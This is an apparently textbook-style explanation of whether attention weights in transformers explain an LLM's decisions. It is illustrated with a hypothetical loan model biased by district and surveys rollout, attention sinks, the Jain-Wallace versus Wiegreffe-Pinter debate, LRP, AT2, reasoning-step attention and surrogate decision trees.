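Since nobody knows the true graph, Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues checked whether the concepts with arrows pointing to the answer could predict it. When Gemini 2 Flash chose among three diseases, these concepts predicted 67% of its diagnoses. Other sets of concepts averaged 61%, and random guessing would get 33%. The graph therefore contains some information about which concepts matter to the diagnosis, but its advantage over other sets is small.

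A larger problem for finding hidden influences is that the model under study proposes the concepts, labels the texts and judges its own edits. The method also assumes that the text affects the answer only through the listed concepts. If the lender's model listed income but left out the district, the district would be missing from the graph. An auditor could still tell that a concept was missing, because two applicants with an income of 45 would have identical labels but get different answers. The auditor would still have to work out which concept it was.

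## How attention weights are computed and displayed

The applicant with an income of 45 in district B might receive the original application with some words shaded, instead of a changed application. The shading comes from attention weights, which the model computed in the same run that produced the refusal, so nobody has to edit the application or query the model again.

### From words to weights

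*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer et al., 2017) introduced the transformer, the type of neural network used in most LLMs. A transformer represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and updates these vectors through a series of layers. Attention is the step that moves information between positions, and without it the vector for the income could not contain information about the district.

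Each layer has several attention heads. A head multiplies every token's vector by three tables of learned numbers, which gives three new vectors per token. The query represents the information a position needs, the key represents the information a position offers, and the value is the information it passes on. To update one position, the head compares that position's query with every key by taking their dot product, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. It divides these scores by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in a query. Softmax, the formula that turns logits into probabilities, then turns the scores into attention weights that sum to 1. Finally, the head adds up the values in proportion to their weights. For all positions at once, this is

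$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values. The division by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores in a useful range. If the entries of queries and keys are independent with a variance of 1, the dot products have a variance of $d$. With 64 entries, a typical score would be about 8 in size, and softmax would often put nearly all the weight on one position. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this slows down learning. Dividing by 8 brings the scores back to a typical size of 1.

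In models that generate text, a mask also stops each position from drawing on later ones. It sets the later positions' scores to $-\infty$ before softmax, which makes their weights exactly zero. If the loan form lists the district before the income, the income's position can draw on the district but not the other way round. Only the last position can draw on the whole application, and the model computes the first token of its answer there. An explanation of the answer therefore starts with the last position's weights.

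### One position by hand

Suppose the application has only three tokens: a start marker, which many models place before every text, then "district B" and "income 45". The last token, "income 45", can attend to itself as well as to the two before it. In one attention head, its scores for the three tokens are 2.0, 0.75 and 0.05 after dividing by $\sqrt{d}$. Softmax raises $e$ to each score, which gives 7.39, 2.12 and 1.05, and divides each result by their sum, 10.56.

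| Token | Score | Weight | Value's push towards refusal | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 2.0 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| district B | 0.75 | 0.20 | +3 | +0.60 |
| income 45 | 0.05 | 0.10 | −1 | −0.10 |

In a real model, a value is a vector. The table reduces it to one number, which is how much it raises the logit for "refuse" relative to the logit for "approve". The table also leaves out later layers, which may transform what the head adds.

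In total, the head pushes towards refusal by 0.50, and the whole push comes from the district. A display of the weights would shade the start marker darkest, although the marker contributes nothing. It would shade the district twice as darkly as the income but would not show that the two push in opposite directions. The applicant might conclude that the income counted against the loan, when in this head it counted slightly in favour.

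*A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (Brauwers and Frasincar, 2022) describes each weight as a direct indication of its input's importance relative to the others. The example shows that this is true only if the values have similar effects.

Each weight also depends on the scores of the other tokens. If the start marker's score fell from 2.0 to 0, the weight of "district B" would rise from 0.20 to 0.51 and its contribution from 0.60 to 1.52, although its own score and value had not changed. The same word can therefore have different shading in two applications because the text differs elsewhere.

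### Too many weights to look at

Different heads have different learned tables, so they produce different weights for the same text. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads per layer because a single head would average kinds of information that are better kept separate. Current models have many more. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) count 1,024 heads in the smallest Llama 3.1 model and 16,128 in the largest. For an application of 100 tokens, the largest model computes about 81 million weights, not counting those the mask sets to zero.

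The most common display of attention weights is a heat map, a grid with one row for each position that receives information and one column for each position that provides it. Darker cells show larger weights. With a causal mask, the cells above the diagonal are blank. The shaded text that an applicant might get is a single row of this grid, laid over the words.

BertViz, a free tool that Vig presented in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (2019), draws lines instead. It prints the text twice, side by side, and connects each token on the left to the tokens it attends to on the right. Thicker lines stand for larger weights, and colours distinguish the heads. A second view shows a thumbnail for every head in the model, so users can find heads with a particular pattern. A third view shows the individual entries of the queries and keys that produced a weight.

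With this tool, Vig found heads in GPT-2 that link each word to the one before it, and others that respond to list items, verbs or acronyms. One head seemed to connect pronouns to people. After "The doctor asked the nurse a question", the attention from "She" went mostly to "nurse", while the attention from "He" went more to "doctor". Vig suggested that such a display could help locate the source of a gender bias. Vig first saw signs of the bias in a counterfactual test, by changing the pronoun and comparing the texts GPT-2 wrote, and then used the display to guess which head was involved.

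Later tools mostly try to make many heads easier to compare or transformers easier to understand. *AttentionViz* (2023) plots queries and keys together in one space, so users can compare many heads at once. Transformer Explainer shows step by step how GPT-2 predicts the next token, and LLM Visualization does the same for the individual matrix multiplications. According to *AnimatedLLM* (2026), these tools are aimed at researchers and other knowledgeable users, while lay users rely on blog posts and videos. The tools are useful for learning how a transformer works, but a refused applicant would learn little from them about the decision.

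A display that shows one shade per word has to combine the heads, and the simplest way is to average them. Averaging can hide the head that matters. Suppose one of the 32 heads in a layer gives the district a weight of 0.90 and the other 31 give it 0.01. The average is about 0.04, which would be almost invisible. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) observes that heads differ in their roles and usefulness, and argues that attention-based methods may need to account for this.

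### Following the weights through the layers

Averaging also ignores how layers build on one another. After the first layer, the vector at the income's position contains some information about the district. If a head in a later layer gives that position a large weight, it may be using information about the district. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the original words.

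Rollout first averages the heads of each layer $l$ into one table of weights, $W_l$. A layer adds what its heads produce to the vector that was already there, so part of each vector passes through unchanged. Rollout assumes that the two parts count equally:

$$A_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which gives each position a weight of 1 on itself. Rollout then multiplies the tables of all $L$ layers:

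$$R = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$$

Each entry of $R$ is a sum over paths. Suppose the three-token application goes through two layers with identical weights. The last position has its weights from the example, 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and the district's position has 0.60 on the start marker and 0.40 on itself. After the adjustment, the last position has 0.35, 0.10 and 0.55, and the district has 0.30 and 0.70. Information from the district can reach the last position by staying in place in the first layer and moving in the second (0.70 × 0.10 = 0.07), or by moving in the first and staying there in the second (0.10 × 0.55 = 0.055). The district's rollout score is the sum of these products, about 0.13. The income scores 0.30 and the start marker 0.57.

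Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer model that predicted whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They replaced one word at a time with a placeholder and measured how much the prediction changed. The correlation with these effects was 0.29 for the final layer's raw weights and 0.71 for the rollout scores.

But that model had no mask. Abnar and Zuidema warned that in models with a mask, rollout would favour the beginning of the text, and the example shows why. The start marker can attend only to itself, so the share of a vector that comes from it can never decrease from one layer to the next. With ten identical layers instead of two, the start marker's rollout score is 0.98 and the district's is 0.02, even though each layer still gives the district a weight of 0.20. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proves more generally that the first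 token's influence grows with depth, regardless of what the text means.

Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, confirmed the problem in four Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models with up to 4 billion parameters. Earlier words consistently had higher rollout scores, with average rank correlations between position and score of 0.54 to 0.91 in magnitude. Attention flow, a second method by Abnar and Zuidema that treats weights as the capacities of pipes, ranked the words exactly from first to last in 383 of 384 Qwen3 prompts. Earlier words score higher because more paths lead from them to the last position, and many tiny contributions add up to a large score. In a 28-layer model, there are 28 paths to the last position from the token just before it, but about $3 \times 10^{27}$ from a token 100 places back.

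Jin and colleagues instead score each word by its single strongest path. They treat a small weight as a high electrical resistance and find the path with the lowest total resistance. Their scores barely depended on position and matched the effects of replacing words much better than rollout's scores did. Their prompts had at most 307 tokens and one-token answers, so it's not clear how well the method would work for a long application and a written explanation.

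### Why the first token gets so much weight

The start marker's weight of 0.70 in the example is realistic. An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of the weight despite carrying little meaning, and it is usually the first token in the text. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) introduced the term. Barbero and colleagues counted the heads in Llama 3.1 that put at least 80% of their weight on the first token, averaged over their prompts. These made up 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% in the 70-billion one and 78% in the 405-billion one.

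One cause of attention sinks is that softmax weights must sum to 1. When no token is relevant to a head, its weight must still go somewhere, and it affects the output least on a token whose value vector is close to zero. In Gemma 7B, Barbero and colleagues examined a head that responds to apostrophes. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head gives it most of the weight. Otherwise the weight goes to the start marker, which has the smallest value vector, so the head changes almost nothing. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) supports this account. It reports that models with up to 1 billion parameters developed no sinks when softmax was replaced with a function whose weights need not sum to 1.

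Barbero and colleagues argue that attention sinks are useful because they stop the layers from blending all positions together. When they changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the model's vectors without the start marker.

A display could leave out the first token and rescale the other weights, but this exaggerates small weights. Suppose a head puts 0.98 of its weight on the start marker, 0.015 on the district and 0.005 on the income. After rescaling, the district appears to have 75% of the weight, even though the head had almost no effect.

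Some developers now give heads another way to contribute almost nothing to the output. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) added a gate that multiplies a head's output by learned, input-dependent factors between 0 and 1. The average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. Heat maps of such a model look more informative, but they don't show the gate's effect. A gate of 0.1 on the head in the example would reduce the district's contribution from 0.60 to 0.06 without changing the heat map.

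OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a different solution, in which each head has a learned number that enters the sum in softmax but belongs to no token. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) explains that this number absorbs weight and adds nothing to the output. If it replaced the start marker in the example, with the same score of 2.0, the district and the income would keep their weights of 0.20 and 0.10, and no token would receive the other 0.70. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) still found first-token sinks in the gpt-oss models, particularly in the middle layers.

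In these models, every other layer also limits each position to a window of 128 tokens. If an application is 500 tokens long, the last position in those layers gives no weight to the first 370 or so, whatever they contain. So a blank area in a heat map can mean that a head could not attend to the text there, as *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) points out for the first token.

### Weighting by the size of the values

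Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed displaying the size of what each token contributes instead of its weight:

$$\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, $f(x_j)$ is the value vector of $j$ in the form the head adds to the result, and the bars denote vector length. In the example, the scores become 0 for the start marker, 0.60 for the district and 0.10 for the income. The start marker disappears from the display, and the district correctly becomes the darkest word.

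Kobayashi and colleagues tested this on 992 passages from Wikipedia with BERT, an early transformer. BERT's heads put large weights on punctuation and on a marker that separates passages, but these tokens generally contributed little. For the separator, larger weights tended to go with shorter value vectors (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the two largely cancelled out. BERT also had shorter value vectors for common words, but it did not give those words smaller weights.

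The length of a vector is never negative, so the income's push towards approval still looks like a small push towards refusal. A long vector may also be irrelevant to the decision if, for example, it carries information about the grammar of the next sentence. To find out whether a word counted for or against the loan, one would have to measure how far its contribution points towards "refuse" rather than "approve", and then account for how later layers change it.

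### What users of a closed model cannot see

A customer who rents a closed model cannot see its attention weights. The customer could run an open model on the same application and display its attention weights, but these would describe only the open model.

Even someone who has the model's files may not get the attention weights automatically. Jin and colleagues note that fused attention kernels, programs that compute attention quickly in one step, do not return the weights. The user has to run slower software that returns them, then store the result. For a 10,000-token prompt, the 1,024 heads of the smallest Llama 3.1 model would fill tables with about 100 billion entries in total, half of them zeros from the mask.

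In some newer models, most layers have no table of softmax attention weights to display. Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, report that 69 of the 93 layers in Kimi K3 use linear attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of computing a softmax weight for every earlier token. A standard heat map could therefore cover only the other 24 layers. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) describes similar layers in Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8. In one Qwen3.8 model, a separate component also selects which blocks of text the main attention can use, and a display of the main attention weights would not show how it chose them.

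*VISTA* (Ahmed, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2026) is intended as a lightweight way to visualise attention in any model. Such a method cannot rely on attention weights, because not every model computes them. Anyone who receives a shaded application therefore needs to know what the shading measures, which layers and heads it covers, and how the first token was handled.

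## Whether attention weights show what determined the answer

Even if the refused applicant knows exactly which attention weights the shaded application displays, the darkest words may not be the ones that led to the refusal. Researchers have argued since 2019 about how much the weights reveal. Most of the early experiments used small classifiers built on an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word and keeps a running memory. These classifiers choose between a few labels, such as a positive or negative review, instead of writing text. They usually have one or two attention layers, while an LLM has hundreds or thousands of attention heads.

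### Comparing the weights with other measures

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. Leave-one-out measures how much the model's output changes when a word is removed. The gradient measures how much the output would change if the numbers that represent the word changed slightly. Jain and Wallace ranked the words in each text by all three measures and checked how well the rankings agreed.

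On film reviews, the correlation between attention and leave-one-out was about 0.30, so the two rankings agreed on the order of about 65% of word pairs, compared with 50% for random rankings. The correlation was higher for hospital notes, at about 0.4, and close to zero for posts about baseball and hockey. Leave-one-out agreed considerably better with gradients than with attention.

The LSTM seems to be the main cause of the low correlation between attention weights and gradients. When Jain and Wallace replaced it with a simple network that processes each word separately, the correlation on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. An LSTM mixes information between positions before the attention layer uses it. The vector at the word "waste" may therefore contain information about the whole review, so a large weight on that vector doesn't mean that the word itself mattered.

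The low correlations of attention weights with gradients and leave-one-out don't prove that attention is wrong, because neither of those measures is a ground truth for what determined the answer. Most words in a long review also hardly matter, so their ranking is close to random, which lowers the correlation even if attention identifies the few important words. Jain and Wallace reply that the same noise should have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out.

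### Different weights with the same answer

In a second group of experiments, Jain and Wallace changed only the trained model's attention weights. They first shuffled the weights among the words 100 times. In one negative film review, the model gave "waste" a large weight and put the probability of a positive review at 0.01. Shuffling typically changed that probability by only 0.006.

They then had a program search for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For the same review, it found weights that highlighted "was" instead of "waste" and still gave an output of 0.01. It found very different weights for many other texts too. Hospital notes that the model had classified as showing diabetes were an exception, probably because only a few words in them indicate the disease.

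The attention head from the lender example shows why such weights are easy to find. It pushed towards refusal by 0.50 in total:

| Token | Value's push towards refusal | Original weight | Contribution | Alternative weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| district B | +3 | 0.20 | +0.60 | 0.375 | +1.125 |
| income 45 | −1 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.625 | −0.625 |
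| Total | | 1 | +0.50 | 1 | +0.50 |

With the alternative weights, the income would be the darkest word, but the head would push towards refusal exactly as before. The three weights only have to sum to 1 and produce a push of 0.50, so infinitely many combinations would work. The film reviews averaged 179 tokens, which leaves far more freedom in choosing the weights.

If a heat map of attention weights could look entirely different without changing the answer, it does not show that the model gave the answer because of the highlighted words. But the model did not compute the alternative weights, and its attention layer might not produce them for any text.

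### Removing what the model attended to

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a more direct test. They set an item's attention weight to zero, rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1, and checked whether the model chose a different label. Their classifiers sorted questions by topic or predicted the ratings of reviews, choosing from five or ten labels.

Some of these models attended to whole sentences in their last layer. Removing the sentence with the largest weight left the label unchanged in more than 85% of texts. This is partly because several sentences can contain the same evidence. For example, any one of three sentences might show that a question is about sport.

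Serrano and Smith therefore removed items in order of attention weight, largest first, until the label changed. If attention ranks items by importance, this should take few removals. It usually took fewer than random order, but often more than ordering by the gradient. In every model that mixed information between positions, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. In models without such mixing, attention did about as well as the gradient or better, which agrees with Jain and Wallace's result for the simple network.

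The rescaling complicates the test because it can change the result even when the removed vector contributed nothing. For example, removing the start marker from the lender's head raises the other weights to 0.67 and 0.33, and the push towards refusal from 0.50 to 1.67. Serrano and Smith rescaled because the result would otherwise shrink in a way that never occurred in training. Their test also removes vectors that already contain information from other words, so it shows whether attention ranks those vectors correctly, but not which words in the text mattered.

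### "Attention is not not explanation"

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to how Jain and Wallace found the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had separated the attention layer from the rest of the model, although a model learns them together, and had searched for new weights for each text individually. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that showing a different explanation is equally good requires a trained model that itself produces the different weights for every text.

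"Attention is not not Explanation" first checked whether the classifiers needed attention by giving every word the same weight. This hardly affected performance on two collections of news texts. On one of them, the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.964 to 0.960. Shuffling the weights of such a model can't reveal much, because the weights hardly matter. For diabetes, the score fell further, from 0.775 to 0.706.

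They also trained the same model eight times from different random starting points. For hospital notes of patients without diabetes, the weights varied a lot between these runs. This variation makes finding very different weights for such notes less surprising, but it also means that a heat map can depend on the random starting point.

Next, they trained the kind of alternative model they had asked for. For each text, training minimised

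$$\text{difference in output} - \lambda \times \text{difference in attention weights}$$

where a larger $\lambda$ rewards weights further from the original model's. On film reviews, an alternative model scored 0.905, as good as the original's 0.902, even though its weights were close to the maximum possible distance from the original's. For diabetes, a similar distance reduced the score from 0.775 to 0.690, but a model with moderately different weights still scored 0.775. Convincing alternatives do exist, then, though they are harder to find than Jain and Wallace's method suggested.

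Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the weights would help a simpler network that processes each word separately. The network had to combine the words using weights from one of four sources. The table shows its F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
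| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Alternative LSTM model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were the most useful on three of the four tasks, and the alternative weights were usually much worse. The original weights therefore mark words that are informative for the task rather than arbitrary ones.

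However, attention weights can be informative for the task without showing what determined a particular answer. If a lender's model always put most of its weight on the income, those weights would help another network predict most loan decisions, but they would mislead an applicant whom the model refused because of the district. The alternative models don't settle the matter either, because two models can give the same answers for different reasons, and the weights of each might correctly describe that model.

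Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a decision depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. They thought their results should make people cautious about treating attention as the one true account of a decision. The two sides were therefore closer than their titles suggest. Neither showed that a word's weight measures its effect on the model's answer, as a reader would assume on seeing an application shaded by attention weight.

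### Words that count against the answer

An attention weight is never negative, so it can't show whether a word supported the answer or opposed it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this misleads. They removed the item with the largest weight and calculated

$$\Delta = c(\text{full input}) - c(\text{input without the item})$$

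where $c$ is the model's confidence in its original answer. If the item supported the answer, removing it lowers the confidence and $\Delta$ is positive. If $\Delta$ is negative, the display has highlighted an item that counted against the answer. For example, if a lender's model is 80% confident in a refusal and 90% confident without the darkest word, that word was helping the applicant.

Liu and colleagues applied the test to nine explanation methods on nine datasets. The models were LSTMs and other small text classifiers, plus several models that answer questions about images, two of them transformers. Most methods often got the direction wrong, and raw attention was the worst. Multiplying each weight by its gradient, which can be negative, helped a great deal.

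The test checks only the most prominent item. If we ignore the start marker, the lender's attention head gives the district the largest weight, and the district does push the decision towards refusal. The display would therefore pass the test, although its shading of the income would mislead the applicant.

### Training attention to be a better explanation

Other researchers have tried to change models so that their attention explains more. Jain and Wallace describe models that select a small set of words and base the prediction on those alone. The words left out can't have affected the prediction directly, but they may have affected which words the model selected. Another approach is to train the weights to match words that people have marked as reasons. This makes the weights a more plausible explanation, but finding out whether they are also a more faithful one would take a separate test.

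A third approach is to make the vectors that attention weights more distinct from one another. Liu and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Mohankumar and others, which found that an LSTM's vectors at different positions tend to be similar. If all the vectors were identical, any set of weights would give the same answer, so more distinct vectors should make the weights matter more. Liu and colleagues also mention two attempts from 2021 to make attention more faithful, but object that these measured only how important the highlighted words were, not whether they counted for or against the answer.

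Training can also make attention weights less informative. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained alternative models to have different attention weights from the original ones, and the models kept their accuracy. A lender could try the same technique to shift the weights away from the district without changing any decisions. If that worked, the heat maps would hide the bias.

### Raw attention in language models

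Transformers mix information between positions in every layer. If mixing made attention hard to interpret in LSTMs, there is little reason to expect raw attention weights to be easier to interpret in an LLM.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) compares cases in which an LLM obeyed an instruction not to use a certain word with cases in which it used the word anyway. Where the pull towards the forbidden word was strongest, the model paid no less attention to "Do not" when it failed, giving those two words 0.006 of its attention in both cases. The forbidden word received 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes. These figures are averages over heads, so a few heads may have behaved differently.

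Attention rollout, which traces the weights through the layers, worked fairly well in Abnar and Zuidema's test on verb forms, but it isn't reliable either. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used rollout to explain BERT's judgements of film reviews and found correlations with leave-one-out of only 0.08 and 0.04. The tasks may explain part of the difference, since verb forms usually depend on one noun, whereas the opinion in a review is spread over many words.

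### Tracing the answer backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the answer's logit among the parts of the model that produced it, working layer by layer back to the input words. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), the shares in each layer should add up to that logit.

The simplest version for attention, CP-LRP, treats the weights as fixed and divides the result among the tokens according to what each contributed. In the lender's attention head, the start marker gets 0, the district +0.60 and the income −0.10. Unlike the raw weights, these shares show that the start marker contributed nothing and that the income counted against refusal. But they don't explain why the head attended to the district. If another word caused this, CP-LRP would give that word no credit for it.

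*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) proposed rules that account for this. The method assigns half of the result to the values and half to the attention weights, then traces the second half back through softmax to the queries and keys. For the lender's head, the district's value gets +0.30 and the income's value gets −0.05. The start marker's score gets −0.35, because a higher score there would have taken weight away from the district. According to the paper, the method takes about as much computation as one backward pass, the step that computes gradients. The paper also reported that, in tests on models including Llama 2 and Mixtral 8x7B, the method gave more faithful results than existing methods.

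You et al. found that the shares the half-and-half rule assigns can depend on the order of multiplication. Suppose a model multiplies three inputs, 2, 3 and 4, to get 24. If it multiplies 2 by 3 first, the rule gives the inputs shares of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, the shares are 12, 6 and 6. Yet both orders compute the same function, and setting any input to zero would remove the whole 24. For two small image classifiers that computed the same function in different orders, the explanations had a correlation of only 0.79.

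They then compared the methods on BERT by measuring each one's correlation with leave-one-out. They also removed words cumulatively, once from the most important word down and once from the least important up, and measured how far apart the two sequences of predictions were. A larger gap means the ranking separates important words from unimportant ones better.

| Method | Correlation, sentences | Correlation, full reviews | Gap, sentences | Gap, full reviews |
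|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

Both versions of LRP beat rollout on every measure, but the table doesn't show which version is better. On full reviews, leave-one-out has a much smaller gap than either version, probably because reviews contain redundant words. If "dull" and "boring" would each be enough for a negative rating, removing one of them changes little, so leave-one-out ranks both low. This also weakens Jain and Wallace's correlation test, because a method can disagree with leave-one-out and still be right.

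BERT is much smaller than current LLMs. Researchers are also still revising the LRP rules. *Revisiting LRP* points out that earlier versions left out the part of a transformer that represents word order, so the shares did not add up correctly.

### Learning which heads to use

Instead of deriving rules, one can learn from experiments which heads are informative. *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, by Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, gives every head a coefficient $\theta_h$ and scores each part $i$ of the input by

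$$\text{score}_i = \sum_h \theta_h \, a_h(i)$$

where $a_h(i)$ is the attention that head $h$ gives to that part, averaged over the tokens of the answer. Their method, AT2, learns the coefficients from ablations, which are runs with parts of the input removed. Each run hides about half of the input at random and records how likely the model still is to give its original answer. AT2 then looks for coefficients that make the total score of the remaining parts track that probability.

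In the earlier example with 32 heads, one head gave the district a weight of 0.90, but averaging hid it. If only this head's weights predicted the effect of removing words in the experiments, AT2 could give it a coefficient of 1 and the others 0. The district's score would then be 0.90.

The researchers trained AT2 on 2,000 texts with 32 ablations each, which took 64,000 runs of the model. AT2 can then explain a new answer in less than half the time of one ordinary run. Estimating the effects separately for each answer takes at least 32 runs for similar quality, so AT2 starts to save computation after about 2,000 explanations.

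The researchers tested AT2 on Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. They removed the five highest-scoring parts of the input to see how much less likely the answer became, and checked whether the scores predicted the effects of random removals. AT2 consistently beat gradients and the plain average of all attention heads, and it roughly matched the method that runs separate ablations for every answer. The plain average did especially badly on Phi-3.5-mini. In one example, that model read a report on an American football game and correctly answered that a kicker's shortest field goal was 21 yards. The plain average gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary word, while AT2 highlighted words related to the field goals. AT2's coefficients worked about as well when learned from general instructions as when learned from the task itself.

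When a question came with several passages, most of them irrelevant, the models answered better if they saw only the passages with the highest AT2 scores.

This is good evidence that attention weights contain usable information about what influenced an answer. However, AT2 assumes that the effects of removing parts add up, and they don't if either of two parts would have been enough to produce the answer. It also uses only the weights, so if a head gives equal weight to a word that supports the answer and a word that opposes it, both get the same contribution from that head. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) also reports an advantage for a learned method, though this one traces answers to a model's heads and other internal parts instead of input words. It scored higher than AttnLRP on all ten tasks in one comparison.

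### Attention between reasoning steps

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and the answer depends on this text as well as on the prompt. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) examines which sentences of the reasoning matter most. It uses 20 attempts at difficult mathematics problems by a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The attempts averaged 144 sentences.

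For each attention head, one study averaged the weights between every pair of sentences and calculated how much attention each sentence received from later ones. It left out pairs fewer than four sentences apart, since nearby sentences get attention anyway. Some heads, which the study calls receiver heads, concentrated on a few sentences, mostly those in which the model made a plan, expressed doubt or checked its work, while calculations received little attention.

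Bogdan and colleagues then checked whether the attended sentences affected the rest of the reasoning. They had the model continue 100 times from just after a sentence and 100 times from just before it, where it could write a different sentence. They compared the two sets of continuations to measure how much the sentence changed what followed. This effect correlated positively with the attention the sentence received from receiver heads in 18 of the 20 attempts, but the average correlation was only 0.22.

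They also blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured how the predictions for later tokens changed. These effects had a correlation of 0.19 with receiver-head attention. They agreed only weakly with the effects measured by rerunning the model too, with a correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences close together. The two experiments measure partly different things, because rerunning the model includes indirect effects through other sentences, while blocking attention is meant to isolate direct ones.

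One problem was to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model first multiplied five digits by four and got 20. Its fourteenth sentence introduced a conversion to decimal, which led to the correct answer, 19. The researchers reran the model from different points and found that this sentence greatly raised the chance of a correct answer. They also blocked attention and found other links, such as one between an early sentence expressing doubt about the 20 and a later one noting that the two results disagreed.

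The researchers tested whether the model needed its receiver heads by switching off 512 of its 1,920 heads. Accuracy fell from 64% to 28% when they switched off the heads that focused most on particular sentences, and to 37% when they switched off other heads in the same layers. With 256 heads switched off, the difference was only four percentage points, well within the margin of error. Receiver heads therefore seem to matter somewhat more than others, but this doesn't show that every sentence they attend to is important.

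A sentence's position also affects its score, because later sentences compete with more earlier ones for attention. Bogdan and colleagues found no sign that this invalidated their results, but corrected for it only minimally. They regard receiver-head scores as useful mainly because computing them requires no further runs of the model.

### From a shaded word to an experiment

Attention weights are an unreliable measure of what determined an answer, but they take little compute and can suggest what to test. If the shading highlights the district in an application, an auditor can change the district from B to A and run the model again. If the refusal becomes an approval, the district mattered, which the shading alone could not show. The auditor should also change some lightly shaded words. If those edits change the answer just as often, the shading did not help find the words that mattered.

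The form has only three fields, so the auditor could test all of them and ignore the attention weights. The weights save work when the input is long. For a loan file of 400 sentences, an auditor might edit the 20 with the highest weights and another 20 chosen at random. Without the random sentences, the auditor would never test the district if its weight was low.

Editing the text is also a safer test than blocking attention inside the model. Bogdan and colleagues note that blocking makes the model process information unlike anything it normally encounters, so the answer may change for that reason alone. Changing the district in an application still gives the lender's model an ordinary input that someone could submit.

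## Building a decision tree that imitates a language model

Edited inputs and attention weights mostly explain one answer at a time. To describe the lender's rule for all applicants, an auditor can collect many of the model's answers and fit a small decision tree to them as a surrogate model.

### How a tree grows

A decision tree sorts inputs using yes-or-no questions. Each internal node contains a question, such as whether the income is at least 40, and each leaf contains a prediction. An input starts at the root, the top node, and follows the branch that matches its answer at each node until it reaches a leaf. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) treats the conditions along this path as the explanation of the tree's prediction.

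Unlike an ordinary decision tree, which learns from correct answers, a surrogate tree learns from the LLM's answers because it should reproduce the LLM's mistakes too.

The program that grows the tree starts with all applications in one group. It tries every available question and keeps the one that best separates approvals from refusals. A common measure of how mixed a group is, if $q$ is the share of approvals in it, is entropy:

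$$H(q) = -q \log_2 q - (1-q) \log_2 (1-q)$$

Entropy is 0 if everyone in the group gets the same answer and 1 if half get each. A question's gain is the entropy of the group minus the average entropy of the two groups it creates, weighted by their size. The invented lender's model approves 73% of all applications, so the entropy at the root is 0.84. The gains are:

| Question | Gain at the root | Gain among incomes of 40 or more |
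|---|---|---|
| Income at least 40? | 0.71 | 0 |
| Income at least 55? | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| District A? | 0.01 | 0.09 |

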